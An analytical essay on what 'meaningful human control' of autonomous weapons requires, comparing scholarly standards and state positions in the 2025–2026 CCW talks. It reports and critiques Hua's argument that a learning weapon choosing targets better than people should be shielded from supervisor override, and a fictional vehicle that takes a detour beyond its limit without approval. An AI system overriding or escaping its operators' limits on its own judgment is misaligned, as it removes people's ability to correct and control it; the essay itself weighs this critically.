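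It also changes the premise, which is now that a person need not decide anything later if nothing relevant is likely to change before the strike. Confidence about that comes from knowing local facts, such as when the market opens or whether a convoy of refugees is on the road.

### Predictable and still wrong

A weapon can also do exactly what its commander expects and break the law. If it reliably destroys every building in a village, and the commander wants that, all the premises hold and the weapon is under human control. People have committed many war crimes with weapons that they controlled perfectly, so this conclusion is not absurd, but it means that control in this sense can't be the only requirement. *Spotlight Session on Autonomous Weapons Systems at ICRC 34th International Conference* (2024) accepts that engineers can make these weapons highly reliable within a narrow range of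 lawful behaviour, but warns that "focusing on predictability is unlikely to reduce awful outcomes".

Schuller's test avoids this problem because it requires people to predict that a weapon will comply with the law, and a weapon that predictably destroys villages fails it. The test therefore protects civilians better, but it is no longer purely a test of control because it also includes a judgement about which effects people may intend.

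Greater accuracy does not answer the objection that a machine should not decide a person's death. Sparrow's *Robots and respect* concedes that practical criticisms do not rule out every use of autonomous weapons in constrained roles against particular kinds of target, then looks for a deeper objection in the foundations of just war theory. McFarland also keeps the two issues apart, suggesting that if dignity requires a person to take part, states could make that a separate rule and not call it control.

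Simpson and Müller go further and expect the objection to fade. People once disliked self-checkout machines but got used to them, and few people now think that killing soldiers with artillery insults them. What counts as disrespect depends partly on convention, so delegating an attack to a machine may stop being disrespectful once robots are common. This may be a good prediction about attitudes, but it is a weaker moral argument, because people can also get used to things they were right to object to.

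### Are soldiers any more predictable?

Commanders send soldiers into battle without knowing what each will do, and soldiers panic, take revenge and misread what they see. Supporters of autonomous weapons ask why a machine with a measured error rate should face a stricter standard. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) argues that if an autonomous weapon obeyed the law as well, on average, as human-operated systems such as drones, there would be strong moral reasons to use it, because fewer soldiers would suffer psychological harm or carry guilt for what they had done.

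The comparison is a fair argument about results but a weak one about control. As the example of the soldiers taking a hill suggested, a commander's control over soldiers may rest largely on their ability to understand orders and to refuse to commit a crime. A machine with neither ability may be under less control than the soldiers are, even if it is easier to predict.

It is also doubtful that machines would be more predictable in the hardest situations. At the ICRC's 2016 expert meeting, a speaker recalled the battle of Fallujah in 2004, in which American marines had to tell fighters from civilians in a split second. The speaker thought people might never be able to predict how a machine would handle that. A machine could, however, wait longer than a soldier for signs that a person was a fighter, which is a reason to expect better results, though not predictable ones.

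Simpson and Müller draw a different lesson from child soldiers. Joseph Kony, who led the Lord's Resistance Army in central Africa, is responsible for killings by the children his group abducted and armed. He is responsible even though they could partly think for themselves, because giving weapons to people who lack the competence to use them is itself wrong. By the same reasoning, a commander who launches an unsuitable weapon can't escape blame by pointing to its autonomy. This answers the worry about a responsibility gap well, but it doesn't show that the commander controls the weapon, since Kony would be guilty whether or not he controlled each killing.

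### Weapons that might do better without approval

Hua rejects the assumption that more human control always protects civilians better. A learning weapon could process far more intelligence than a person and keep updating its plans as the battle changed. A supervisor might be unable to follow its reasoning, and would then have no sound basis for approving or rejecting an attack. Hua models such a weapon on AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself and found strong moves that human players had not considered.

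In Hua's main example, a weapon selects target X, where a strike would kill ten civilians. A supervisor overrides it and chooses target Y, which looks more lawful because it resembles familiar cases. But some of the facts differ from those cases, and Y turns out worse. (Hua writes that Y causes fewer than ten casualties, but the argument makes sense only if it causes more.) If the weapon really does choose targets better, the duty to spare civilians would require the army to prevent the supervisor from overriding it. Hua therefore rejects a proposal by the legal scholar Peter Margulies that a person should always be able to override the weapon, and that the weapon should request human review in risky places such as cities.

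Even so, Hua thinks armies keep some duties. Schuller's test sets the minimum, and beyond it a weapon should comply with the law as predictably as feasible, a standard Hua calls "optimal predictability". Testers should also try the weapon with many different operators, because some will trust it too much and others will interfere when it makes a good but surprising choice.

Human approval is indeed worth only what it adds, but the argument's comparison with Go is weak. AlphaGo Zero could learn by playing itself because the rules of Go are fixed, both players see the whole board and the winner is always certain. A weapon designed to minimize civilian deaths may never receive data on how many people were in a building it destroyed. The supervisor may also be unable to tell a brilliant choice from a malfunction, and so should defer only if strong independent evidence shows that the weapon's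 surprising choices usually turn out well.

That evidence is hard to get for a weapon that keeps learning. The Future of Life Institute's *Who's to Blame (Part 5)* points out that to foresee what such a machine will do, a person must also know what it has learned since its release. Wallach considers it impossible to retest a constantly learning system. McFarland, replying to a reader, says developers would have to guarantee in advance that anything the weapon learned stayed within legal and ethical limits. He leaves open whether that means anticipating every possible change.

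A speaker at the ICRC's meeting suggested letting a weapon learn some functions while programmers strictly limited others, but noted that the limits could easily miss something. A ground robot might obey tight rules about what it attacks but be free to choose its route, and cause damage by driving through a village. The second premise is probably false for a weapon that learns freely, since nobody understands its behaviour well. If Hua is right that such a weapon would still save lives, that is a reason to do without human control in such cases, not a reason to say that the weapon is under control.

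### The ship's gun, the loitering munition and the landmine

The argument works best for the ship's automatic gun. An engagement takes seconds, so a later decision would add little, and the crew can watch the sky before they switch the gun on. The gun mainly casts doubt on the second premise, because objects that look like missiles can include friendly aircraft. In 2016 a speaker told the ICRC's experts that there had been no reports of collateral damage from comparable land-based guns in 11 years. Another said that Iron Dome, Israel's defence against rockets, intercepted almost 90% of its targets but had sometimes misidentified friendly aircraft as threats. The crew's control therefore depends on keeping track of who else is flying nearby, and they would lose much of that control if they left the gun on for a month beside a busy air route.

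The second premise is harder to defend for a loitering munition that hunts radars, because its crew don't know which radar it will attack. The third is harder to defend too, since a mobile radar has plenty of time to move next to a school during a nine-hour search. An army could avoid most of these problems. If the crew had located four radars in open desert and launched four munitions that could search only that site, and only for 20 minutes, the attack would be much like one with missiles. The same munition can therefore be under control on some missions but not others.

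The landmine is the hardest case for the view that understanding a weapon is enough to control it. If knowing what sets off a mine counted as understanding its behaviour, the second premise would make the mine one of the best-controlled weapons. The premise is plausible only if "behaviour" includes the mine's effects on whoever sets it off, which the soldier who buries it can't know. The premise about later decisions fails even more clearly, because a mine can still explode after the war has ended.

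## Standards that combine operators and predictability

An operator may approve bad strikes out of habit, and a commander who understands a weapon well may not know what has changed since launch. Several authors have therefore proposed standards that combine human involvement in the attack with knowledge gained beforehand. They disagree mainly about how far either can make up for a lack of the other.

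### Sharkey's five levels

Noel Sharkey, a roboticist, chaired the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group critical of autonomous weapons. Sharkey (2018), in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, distinguished five levels of control:

1. A person deliberates about the target before starting any attack.
2. Software lists targets and a person chooses which to attack.
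3. Software selects a target and a person must approve the attack.
4. Software selects a target and a person has a limited time to veto the attack.
5. Software selects a target and attacks without human involvement.

Sharkey bases his assessment of the levels on psychology. People can reason automatically, which is fast and suits practised tasks such as riding a bicycle, or deliberately, which is slow, takes attention and memory, and easily breaks down under stress. Judging a target requires deliberation, because people who reason automatically suppress doubt, invent intentions, favour whatever the computer suggests and ignore missing evidence. An operator may see people loading muckrakes onto a truck and conclude that they are loading rifles. A man firing a rifle may look like a fighter until the operator looks around and sees a wolf hunting the man's goats.

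Level 1 is Sharkey's ideal. Level 2 could be acceptable if people have enough time for each target, although they may be tempted to take the top entry on a ranked list. Sharkey rejects Level 3 because of automation bias, citing an experiment by Cummings with an interface for supervising Tomahawk missiles in flight. When the computer's recommendations were wrong, operators who only had to approve them became significantly less accurate. At Level 4, the attack goes ahead unless someone objects in a limited time, which undermines the law's presumptions in favour of civilians. Sharkey partly blames this kind of hurried veto for the Patriot's attacks on friendly aircraft. At Level 5, no person deliberates about the attack.

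Levels 2 and 3 differ less than these verdicts suggest. If the list contains only one target, choosing it and approving it are the same act. An operator who spends ten minutes checking a single recommendation against recent imagery probably judges better than one who spends a minute picking from a list of twenty.

Sharkey's five conditions for meaningful control are more useful than the levels. The operator or commander must know the situation in the target area when the attack starts, be able to notice and react to changes, be mentally engaged in the attack, have time to deliberate, and have a quick way to stop the attack. But none of the conditions requires them to know the software's error rate, so a careful crew that overestimates the software's reliability could still meet all five.

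### A strict default with agreed exceptions

Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019), in *Filling the Empty Box*, argue that any single formula for all weapons will be too permissive or too restrictive. They adopt the levels of human control from Sharkey's *Staying in the loop* (2016), but let the required level vary. Level 1 or 2 is the default. A government may use a level with less human control only under an exception that states have agreed on internationally and written as an "if-then" rule.

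The "if" part covers what the weapon is for, where it operates and how it works, and the "then" part sets the level of control. For example, if a gun fires only at incoming rockets, from a fixed base, with software that does not learn, then a supervisor who can stop it is enough. Amoroso and Tamburrini suggest three exceptions:

- Level 3 for targets that people chose during planning. The operator only has to confirm that nothing has happened since then to make the attack unlawful.
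- Level 3 for attacks on people or crewed vehicles in places without civilians, such as the stretch of the Korean border where South Korea has placed a robot sentry. A person can still notice soldiers who are wounded or surrendering.
- Level 4 for purely defensive weapons such as Iron Dome.

In *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, Amoroso and Tamburrini also accept Level 4 for Phalanx, an American automatic gun that defends ships. They treat loitering, learning and swarming as reasons for stricter control because these abilities can make a weapon less predictable. They rule out Level 5 for every weapon, so predictability can reduce the operator's role but never remove it.

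Amoroso and Tamburrini describe Level 4 slightly differently from Sharkey. Sharkey's version gives a person "restricted time to veto", while theirs has a supervisor who can override the weapon and abort the attack. When a missile is seconds away, the supervisor has limited time under either description.

In their view, human control has three purposes: to prevent malfunctions from causing unlawful harm, to make someone accountable, and to ensure that a moral agent makes decisions about people's lives. A supervisor with two seconds to react can do little to prevent harm from a malfunction. The third purpose hardly applies when the target is a missile with nobody aboard. The ship's gun seems to be acceptable mainly because of the kind of target it shoots at, and the supervisor adds less than the label "Level 4" implies.

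### Limits that can compensate for one another

Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint report by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC, begin with the ways an army can limit a weapon. They identify three kinds of control:

- Controls on the weapon restrict its types of target, search area, running time and destructive effects. They include fail-safes that shut the weapon down if it leaves its permitted area.
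- Controls on the surroundings keep civilians away, through exclusion zones, barriers and warnings, or confine the weapon to places where there are none.
- Controls on the relation between people and the machine let someone supervise it, intervene and switch it off.

Most situations will require all three, but where one is weak, the others can become stricter. A ship's crew cannot judge a large number of incoming missiles one by one, so tighter limits on the gun and its surroundings must compensate. If an enemy may jam the radio link, the army should plan for the loss of supervision by limiting the weapon to fewer types of target and adding a fail-safe.

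Whatever the mix of human operation and predictability, users must have "reasonable certainty" about the weapon's effects in the place where they use it, and they must exercise judgement and intent in each attack. Boulanin and colleagues think weapons that attack people will probably always need a person to supervise or decide, because a soldier may surrender at any moment. Weapons that attack objects might not need supervision in some narrow circumstances.

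Supervision can require many people. Boulanin and colleagues cite Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke's formula, in which the number of people needed equals the number of vehicles, plus the number of payloads, plus one safety officer. One drone with one payload would need three people, and eight such drones would need 17. An army that followed this formula would lose most of the staffing advantage of letting one operator direct eight drones.

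The scheme also covers what operators actually do. If they rubber-stamp the software's choices, the weapon may be an autonomous one "masquerading" as remote-controlled, according to Boulanin and colleagues.

The scheme gives no way to calculate how one control trades off against another, such as whether halving the search area makes up for removing the supervisor. At a workshop in 2019, experts applied the controls to fictional missions on land, at sea and in the air, and the results suggested that no single combination would suit every situation. Armies would have to work out the combination case by case, and they can get it wrong. For example, they relied on fences and warning signs to protect civilians from landmines, but these measures failed.

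### Control through the whole targeting process

Ekelhof's example of an F-16 pilot who never sees the target suggests that control can lie in the work many people do before the attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini describe a Dutch version of this idea, the "wider loop", in which commanders exert control when they plan the attack. *Meaningful human command* (2023), a chapter by Kate Devitt, outlines an Australian version with five stages. In order, they are law, policy and design; testing and certification; guidance from the government and military; the decision to deploy the weapon; and the decision to use it.

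Early control matters because operators can't add an abort function in the middle of a battle. But Amoroso and Tamburrini point out that control at the planning stage suits only targets that planners know about and can locate, not those the weapon comes across later. Boulanin and colleagues likewise hold that earlier human involvement cannot replace control at the point of use. In Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control*, an ICRC legal adviser adds that armies may need to design weapons to work at human speed.

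These objections are convincing for a munition that hunts radars, since its planners cannot know which radar it will hit.

### Advance control directives

Devitt's own proposal would require one commander to study the weapon's behaviour much more closely before launch. An "advance control directive" would record what a machine may do while nobody can intervene. It is modelled on the advance care directive, in which patients record which treatments they want or refuse in case they later become unable to decide.

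The commander would prepare the directive with lawyers, engineers and simulation experts. They would slow down simulations of fast systems, such as defences against cyberattack, and speed up simulations of slow ones, such as long undersea patrols, so that people could follow the decisions. The directive would cover:

- the machine's capabilities and the conditions in which it can work
- the permitted missions, and the law and policy that apply to them
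- the commander's goals and attitude to risk, and who is responsible for what
- safety procedures, the recovery of damaged machines and the records to keep for later review

The commander who signs the directive would need to know the machine intimately, and senior leaders would need to understand its main decision points. This would help satisfy the tracing condition, because the same person would understand the weapon and accept responsibility for it. Devitt also draws on informed consent, arguing that commanders who receive only part of the relevant information cannot make an autonomous decision and so cannot take moral responsibility for the result.

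Devitt acknowledges, however, a wealth of evidence that medical care directives have little connection to the outcomes that matter, because a patient's condition changes quickly and conversations rarely cover every possibility. Devitt answers that armies can restrict machines to functions they can plan for, and that a machine's decisions, unlike a patient's, will not change. But an unchanging decision is dangerous if the target has become a hospital since the commander signed. The analogy also fails because commanders, unlike patients, would be signing for other people's bodies.

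Devitt leaves the specific prohibitions and limits to each state. A directive could therefore be thorough and still authorize too much.

### Commander's intent in place of control

A 2026 chapter also titled *Meaningful human command*, by Adam Hepworth and colleagues, goes further by proposing to replace control with command. They argue that continuous supervision wastes the speed of autonomous machines and depends on radio links that an enemy can attack. They favour "mission command", in which a commander states the purpose, the limits and the desired result, and a subordinate, which could be a machine, chooses how to achieve it.

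Hepworth and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional driverless vehicle that takes a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander picks one of three routes, puts concealment before speed, and tells the vehicle to report with a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5% to the journey time. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the alternative adds 7%. The vehicle's message doesn't get through, but it takes the detour anyway, and the commander approves the decision afterwards. They present this as the kind of initiative a commander would expect from a human subordinate.

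That may be sensible for an ambulance, but a weapon that did the same would ignore a limit when nobody could be reached. For example, a munition that left its search area to complete its mission might enter a village that the commander had meant to exclude. The American policy on unintended engagements is safer because it requires a weapon that cannot finish its attack within the intended time to stop or ask for instructions.

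Hepworth and colleagues also say that, in their approach, designers would shape the machine's choices through constraints and preferences rather than try to predict its actions, which may not always be possible. But if nobody supervises a weapon or can predict what it will do, its users control it only through limits that it cannot override, and the machine in the example relaxes one of its limits.

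### Scoring control from 0 to 1

Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, proposed measuring control with a single number. Their method is for cyber weapons, programs that choose their own targets and actions within limits a state has authorized. It rates five things from 0 to 1: how well the state understands the program, can predict its targets, can override it, has time to intervene and can audit its actions afterwards. The total is a weighted sum:

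Score = 0.25 × understanding + 0.25 × prediction + 0.30 × override + 0.10 × time + 0.10 × audit

Nayak and colleagues, for example, give Stuxnet, a program that attacked Iranian uranium centrifuges, scores of 0.60 for understanding, 0.55 for prediction, 0.29 for override, 0.35 for time and 0.30 for audit. The weighted scores are 0.150, 0.138, 0.087, 0.035 and 0.030, which add up to 0.44.

The pass mark rises with the probability that the target is civilian, reaching 0.875 at 85% and 0.98 for wholly civilian targets. It is also based on the assumption that an attack's military advantage must be at least 15 times the harm to civilians, a ratio that no court has adopted. Nayak and colleagues scored eleven real operations at 0.19 to 0.66, well below 0.875. An imaginary, well-governed defensive system reached 0.91, but three instances of a language model that scored it independently gave it only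 0.80 to 0.82.

The weights are illustrative, but better ones would not fix the main flaw. In any weighted sum, a high mark on one item can offset a zero on another. Suppose a ship's gun earned full marks for everything except time, where it got zero because its crew could never see a mistake soon enough to use the off switch. It would score 0.90 and pass at 0.875. With that pass mark, a system can score zero on any one item that weighs less than 0.125, including time or audit, and still pass.

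Nayak and colleagues give a similar example, in which a system with 0.60 for override and perfect marks elsewhere scores 0.88 overall. They therefore also require a minimum on each item. This solves the problem but makes the total redundant as a test, because any system that meets all the minimums reaches the pass mark. The total is then useful mainly for comparing systems.

Nayak and colleagues also recognize that defensive systems often lack an override by design because they must act at machine speed. They suggest that such systems may need a separate threshold, which would be an exception of the kind Amoroso and Tamburrini propose.

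### Five weapons under four standards

The table applies the main standards to the five test cases. Some verdicts are inferences because the sources do not cover every weapon. "Planning only" means that control ends once commanders have planned and approved the mission. The table omits advance control directives and commander's intent because they describe how to prepare and instruct a machine but do not set a minimum requirement.

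| Weapon | Sharkey | Amoroso and Tamburrini | Boulanin and colleagues | Planning only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Piloted drone with an attentive crew** | Acceptable (Level 1) | Acceptable (default) | Acceptable as remote control | Acceptable |
| **Ship's automatic gun** | Unacceptable (Level 4) | Acceptable as an agreed exception | Acceptable with narrow targets, clear surroundings and supervision | Acceptable |
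| **Loitering munition that hunts radars** | Unacceptable (Level 5) | Unacceptable (Level 5) | Possibly acceptable for a short search far from civilians | Acceptable |
| **Drone that loses its link after lock-on** | Doubtful, since nobody can abort | Probably acceptable, since a person chose the target | Probably acceptable with a fail-safe | Acceptable |
| **Landmine** | Unacceptable (Level 5) | Unacceptable (Level 5) | Unacceptable against people, possibly acceptable against vehicles in a closed area | Acceptable if planners approved the site and type |

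The verdicts on the ship's gun differ because Sharkey assumes that a hurried veto is unacceptable whatever the weapon shoots at, while Amoroso and Tamburrini assume that it matters less when the weapon is purely defensive. The Patriot accidents show that even a defensive weapon can mistake a crewed aircraft for a missile. Boulanin and colleagues deal with that risk more directly by keeping other aircraft out of the area.

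Amoroso and Tamburrini think limits on the loitering munition's area and time of operation cannot replace a person's choice of the individual radar. Their exception for planned targets might apply if a crew had already located four radars in open desert, but someone would still have to confirm each attack. Boulanin and colleagues, by contrast, could accept the same mission without supervision if the limits made its effects sufficiently certain.

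Standards differ on whether control must last until impact, which matters when a drone loses its link. Sharkey's conditions include a means of stopping the attack. Read strictly, they would also exclude fire-and-forget missiles and unguided bombs, which seems excessive. Amoroso and Tamburrini's levels depend on who selects the target and starts the attack, so losing the link later does not change the level.

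Only the planning standard allows anti-personnel mines, because under that standard a decision can remain valid for years without anyone checking it again. This is a good reason to reject planning as a sufficient standard on its own, even though every other standard also depends on good planning.

### The trouble with flexible and rigid rules

Outsiders would find it hard to verify a flexible standard. An inspector can measure a missile's range, but the level of human control may be a software setting. A drone could require human approval to attack during an inspection and attack without it the next day. Limits on area and duration may exist only in mission files that armies keep secret. Amoroso and Tamburrini want a treaty to require transparency and verification, but a government at war has strong reasons to withhold the relevant records.

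Flexible standards are also easy to interpret too broadly. One version of Amoroso and Tamburrini's exception for defence covers weapons that protect "human-occupied sites or vehicles". A tank advancing into a town is a human-occupied vehicle, so the exception would cover a device that shoots down rockets aimed at the tank, but it might also cover a gun that automatically kills the people who launch them. Terms such as "reasonable certainty", or the "context-appropriate" control in the UN drafts, leave governments similar room to judge in their own favour.

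A rigid rule leaves less room for such arguments, although inspectors would find it just as hard to check whether a person really approved an attack. But it also forbids defensive systems that few people oppose. Sharkey's standard would require navies to give up automatic guns such as Phalanx and Israel to stop operating Iron Dome automatically. Governments would probably either refuse to join a treaty with this standard or ignore its ban on these systems.

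A strict default with a short list of exceptions seems the best compromise, provided that each exception names the permitted targets, such as incoming rockets, rather than a purpose such as "defence". Governments would then have to argue for each exception before using it. But states would have to agree on every exception, and if they did so by consensus, as the GGE does, one government could block a weapon safer than those already on the list.

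## What states have accepted and refused

In September 2026, 128 countries accepted by consensus that armies need control and human judgement when they use lethal autonomous weapons. They did not agree that a person must decide on each attack, and a requirement that the weapons be predictable and reliable was cut from the text at the last minute. Each government therefore has considerable freedom to decide what control means, as several of the most powerful ones had wanted.

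### Why American policy speaks of judgment

The United States had a written policy before the UN's experts first met. Directive 3000.09, which the Defense Department issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to operate the weapon or approve each attack. In a 2018 paper, the United States explained that it avoids the word "control" because a person can control a weapon while exercising little judgement. The term "appropriate" is deliberately flexible. A person can exercise judgement about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and a commander can decide all of these before launch.

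American policy is closer to assured predictability than to remote control, although the directive sets no maximum error rate. Besides the rule against unintended engagements, the directive requires weapons to work as anticipated in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before the armed forces receive them, but supervised guns that defend ships and bases against incoming missiles are exempt from this review.

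The directive may soon change. In June 2026 President Trump signed a national security memorandum that gave the department 90 days to update it. The government had not published a new version by late September, according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua's summary of Washington Post reporting, *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* ("US and Russia reported to have weakened safety clauses in UN talks on AI weapons") (谭, 2026).

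### China, Russia and Britain

China readily uses the word "control", which the American directive avoids. On 1 September 2026 its delegate told the GGE that human control should be "a core element" of the text and that judgement is part of control. (The United Nations transcript, like those of the other sessions, is unofficial and was produced by speech-recognition software.) But China resisted most of the measures that would put human control into practice. It asked the chair to delete the limits on scale, duration and area and keep only the limit on types of targets, arguing that armies can satisfy the law in different ways on different battlefields. It also wanted designers to include deactivation and self-destruction only "as needed".

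In a 2022 working paper, China proposed a ban on "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and listed five features. Such a weapon is lethal, runs without human intervention from start to finish, cannot be stopped, kills indiscriminately and learns in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all five, the ban would cover almost nothing an army would want to buy. A munition that hunts radars, for example, would fall outside it because its target library is fixed.

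Russia also calls human control important but wants each state to choose how to exercise it. In September 2026, at a meeting to prepare the CCW's Review Conference, it said that existing law fully applies, that it saw no convincing arguments for new restrictions, and that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm done in war. The statement appears in the unofficial transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. A state that chooses its own form of control and judges its own compliance commits itself to little, though much of the law of war has the same limitation.

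Britain holds that judgement must be human, but it treats control as a broader category. Its delegate told the GGE that "human mechanisms of control are only one facet" of what compliance may require. On this view, a software limit or a rule about where to use the weapon is also a measure of control, because it puts someone's legal judgement into effect. Britain cited the rule on precautions in attack, which requires judgements about expected effects. Its position resembles the ministers' claim in 2013 that someone always sets the parameters, but it is more demanding because the parameters must reflect a judgement about what the attack will do.

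The American and Chinese governments both spoke of human control in November 2026, after Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that China's account of the talks said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (2026) reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. Neither formula settles the dispute between remote control and predictability, because a government could honour either formula by having a commander approve a mission before launch.

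### The states that want a treaty

Support for a treaty grew quickly. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's draft (Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). A year later Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiations, including 70 of the CCW's 128 parties, or about 55%. During the Review Conference in November, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gave a higher count, but a state can support a binding instrument without being ready to negotiate on this draft.

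Many of these governments initially favoured the phrase "meaningful human control". Belgium reminded the group that "human judgement and control" was already a compromise for states that had wanted the stronger phrase. Bangladesh, which called for immediate negotiations, warned that human involvement must not become "merely remote or procedural". It wanted people to judge the circumstances of the attack as well as its general legality.

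Few delegations at the session argued that an operator should decide on every strike. Sri Lanka came closest to demanding remote control. It opposed any mention of "indirect" control, which it said would let machines attack without active, real-time supervision and reduce control to programming before the mission. It also argued that courts would find it hard to attribute a crime to a commander whose control was purely technical. But it said it understood the practical difficulties and would welcome a compromise.

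### From general principles to detailed limits

States did not choose between remote operation and assured predictability in their first agreed wording, the eleven guiding principles that the CCW's members endorsed in 2019. Under one principle, humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons because accountability cannot pass to machines. Another says that interaction between people and machines may take various forms at different stages of a weapon's life. The group's 2019 report added that armies must apply distinction, proportionality and precautions through a chain of "responsible command and control by human beings".

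In 2025 the chair, Robert in den Bosch, asked delegates more explicitly whether the law always requires direct control while a weapon selects and attacks a target. He also asked whether people could sometimes exercise control "in a more indirect manner", for instance before the weapon selects anything. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* reproduces his questions.

The draft of December 2025, which the chair called a rolling text because he kept revising it, allowed for both. "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" could vary with the situation. But the draft also prohibited the use of a weapon if its "effects in attack cannot be anticipated and limited" as IHL requires. This is a rule about operational predictability, although the GGE on LAWS draft contained neither "predictable" nor "reliable". It also listed measures that states should take:

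- limit the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of engagements
- prevent the weapon from significantly changing its mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning during the mission
- make sure that someone can deactivate it in time, or that it can destroy or disable itself
- confine it to a defined perimeter and to military objects

The chair circulated the next major draft on 7 July 2026. According to the ICRC, it kept the prohibition and required human judgement and control, as well as adequate predictability and reliability in the weapon's identification, selection and engagement functions. It also included provisions on traceability and explainability. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged states to adopt this draft or a stronger one. The draft dropped the restriction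 to military objects but was otherwise probably the most demanding version of 2026. It covered both limits on how armies use the weapon and assurance about the weapon itself.

### Who or what exercises control

At the group's last session, on 31 August, much of the argument was about where to put the word "human". The July draft had "human judgement and control", while the chair's later suggestions used "control and human judgement". Israel welcomed the change because readers might take the older phrase to mean controlling the weapon throughout its operation. In Israel's view, people can exercise judgement through the design, the parameters, the planning and the decision to activate. Pakistan objected that the new order could suggest that a machine might control itself. People set the boundary, the time limit and the target profile, so the control is human too.

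Both readings fit a weapon whose software stops it at the edge of a search area that a person chose. It matters more whether the weapon could move that edge by itself.

The next sentence of the chair's suggestion had larger consequences. It allowed people to exercise control "directly or indirectly", provided they determined from the anticipated effects that the attack would comply with IHL. This is close to the argument that a predictable weapon is a controlled one. Pakistan feared that a commander could satisfy the paragraph by making an honest determination beforehand, even if the commander could not restrain the weapon afterwards. Norway similarly pointed out that attackers have a legal duty of constant care, which can require them to reassess an attack when circumstances change. Israel had the opposite objection, that IHL does not require a human determination for each use.

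Ireland proposed that people must "retain the capacity to give effect to that judgment" throughout the weapon's operation. Singapore objected that this would be impossible in air defence when a threat arrives within seconds, because no person could intervene meaningfully. Finland noted that every weapon reaches a point after which no person can abort the attack, although an autonomous weapon's own software might still be able to.

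Norway thought these objections misread the proposal. On its reading, people would have to be able to apply a new judgement to the weapon whenever the law required one, but they would not need to control it constantly. That seems right, and it distinguishes sensibly between the test cases. It would require little of a ship's gun crew, who have no time for a new judgement, but for a munition that searches for hours it might require a working radio link or a much shorter search.

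Pakistan also distinguished between a commander's diligence and the ability to control the weapon, since a very diligent commander may still have no means of restraining it. The American proposals emphasized what people must do to comply with the law, and Pakistan worried that this approach would treat diligence as sufficient.

### Duties or examples

States also disagreed about whether the listed limits are duties. The ICRC said all of them apply to every autonomous weapon, even if the details vary. It considered this a modest requirement, since the text set no maximum area or running time, and armies already limit the weapons they have. Israel regarded the list as examples of practical tools that armies may use where appropriate. Australia could not support wording that required the measures in all circumstances, and Canada did not consider them cumulative obligations.

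The chair's compromise was an opening sentence that called the measures neither mandatory nor optional. Norway found it "quite clever", and it was probably good diplomacy, but an officer could not tell from it whether a mission needs a time limit.

The American position lay between these two and was in some respects stricter than the draft. The United States considered three measures always necessary: a responsible human chain of command, an assessment of the anticipated effects, and steps to limit harm to civilians. Feasibility affects how thorough these measures must be but does not remove the duty to take them. The American delegate also objected to the statement that users "can" limit a weapon's effects, because he said the rules require people to limit harm, not merely to be able to.

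The United States was more cautious about what happens after launch. It proposed measures to redirect, suspend or cancel an attack, and to deactivate a weapon that no longer serves its military purpose. It took the deactivation measure from the CCW's existing rules on mines. Both kinds of measure were required only "to the extent feasible". This qualification would let an army launch a weapon that nobody can recall if it judged a radio link impracticable. The December 2025 draft had been firmer on this point, although it would have accepted a self-destruct mechanism in place of a link.

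The chair's suggestions also removed the limit on the number of engagements, which Denmark welcomed. The ICRC, Norway and Nigeria wanted it restored, although Norway accepted that "scale of operation" already covers it. The removal could matter because such a limit guards against a fault that repeats.

Israel also wanted to prohibit changes to a weapon's mission parameters only where they would violate IHL, because lawful updates might take place without a person's involvement. Its proposal would let a weapon widen its own search, and users might learn only afterwards whether the result was lawful. Belgium asked that a person operating the system approve such changes, because the draft would have allowed the weapon to send its request to an employee of the manufacturer instead.

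### How predictability left the text

On 2 September the group discussed the paragraph on predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. Mexico, Panama, Peru and Spain supported it. Ukraine, which has more experience of these weapons than most states, said that wanting a predictable and reliable weapon was "ordinary common sense" for any responsible user. Australia and Singapore wanted to add "adequately" or "sufficiently" before the terms, and Japan was open to this. The qualifier makes sense because no weapon is perfectly predictable, but it leaves each army to decide what is adequate.

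Britain noted that none of the terms has a distinct legal meaning. It was particularly concerned about "traceable", which some readers might take to mean that investigators can trace an attack to a responsible person. Engineers use the word for the ability to reconstruct the data and logic behind a system's output. Britain therefore preferred to refer only to explainability.

According to the unofficial United Nations transcript of 3 September, the chair said some delegations, which he did not name, considered these concepts neither agreed terms of IHL nor terms with a shared interpretation. His revised draft of that morning kept the paragraph and explained what the concepts required. The United States responded that the group should state existing legal principles accurately and clearly mark anything that was not an existing legal principle. Russia welcomed the draft as progress but said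 several points still needed work.

Two observers, Utrecht University and the Asia Pacific Institute for Law and Security, gave the best answer to the legal objection. In the United Nations transcript of 2 September, they concede that no IHL treaty lists predictability as a separate requirement, but argue that the existing rules presuppose it, because attackers cannot assess proportionality or take precautions unless they can foresee an attack's effects. They also suggested writing the substance of each term into other paragraphs, so that it would stay in the text if states rejected the terms themselves.

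The observers found support for predictability in the prohibition on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate, for reliability in the provisions on testing and biased data, and for explainability in the requirement that people understand a weapon's effects. Traceability had the least support elsewhere in the text. The observers proposed that states keep records, such as operational logs, from which they could reconstruct what a weapon had done.

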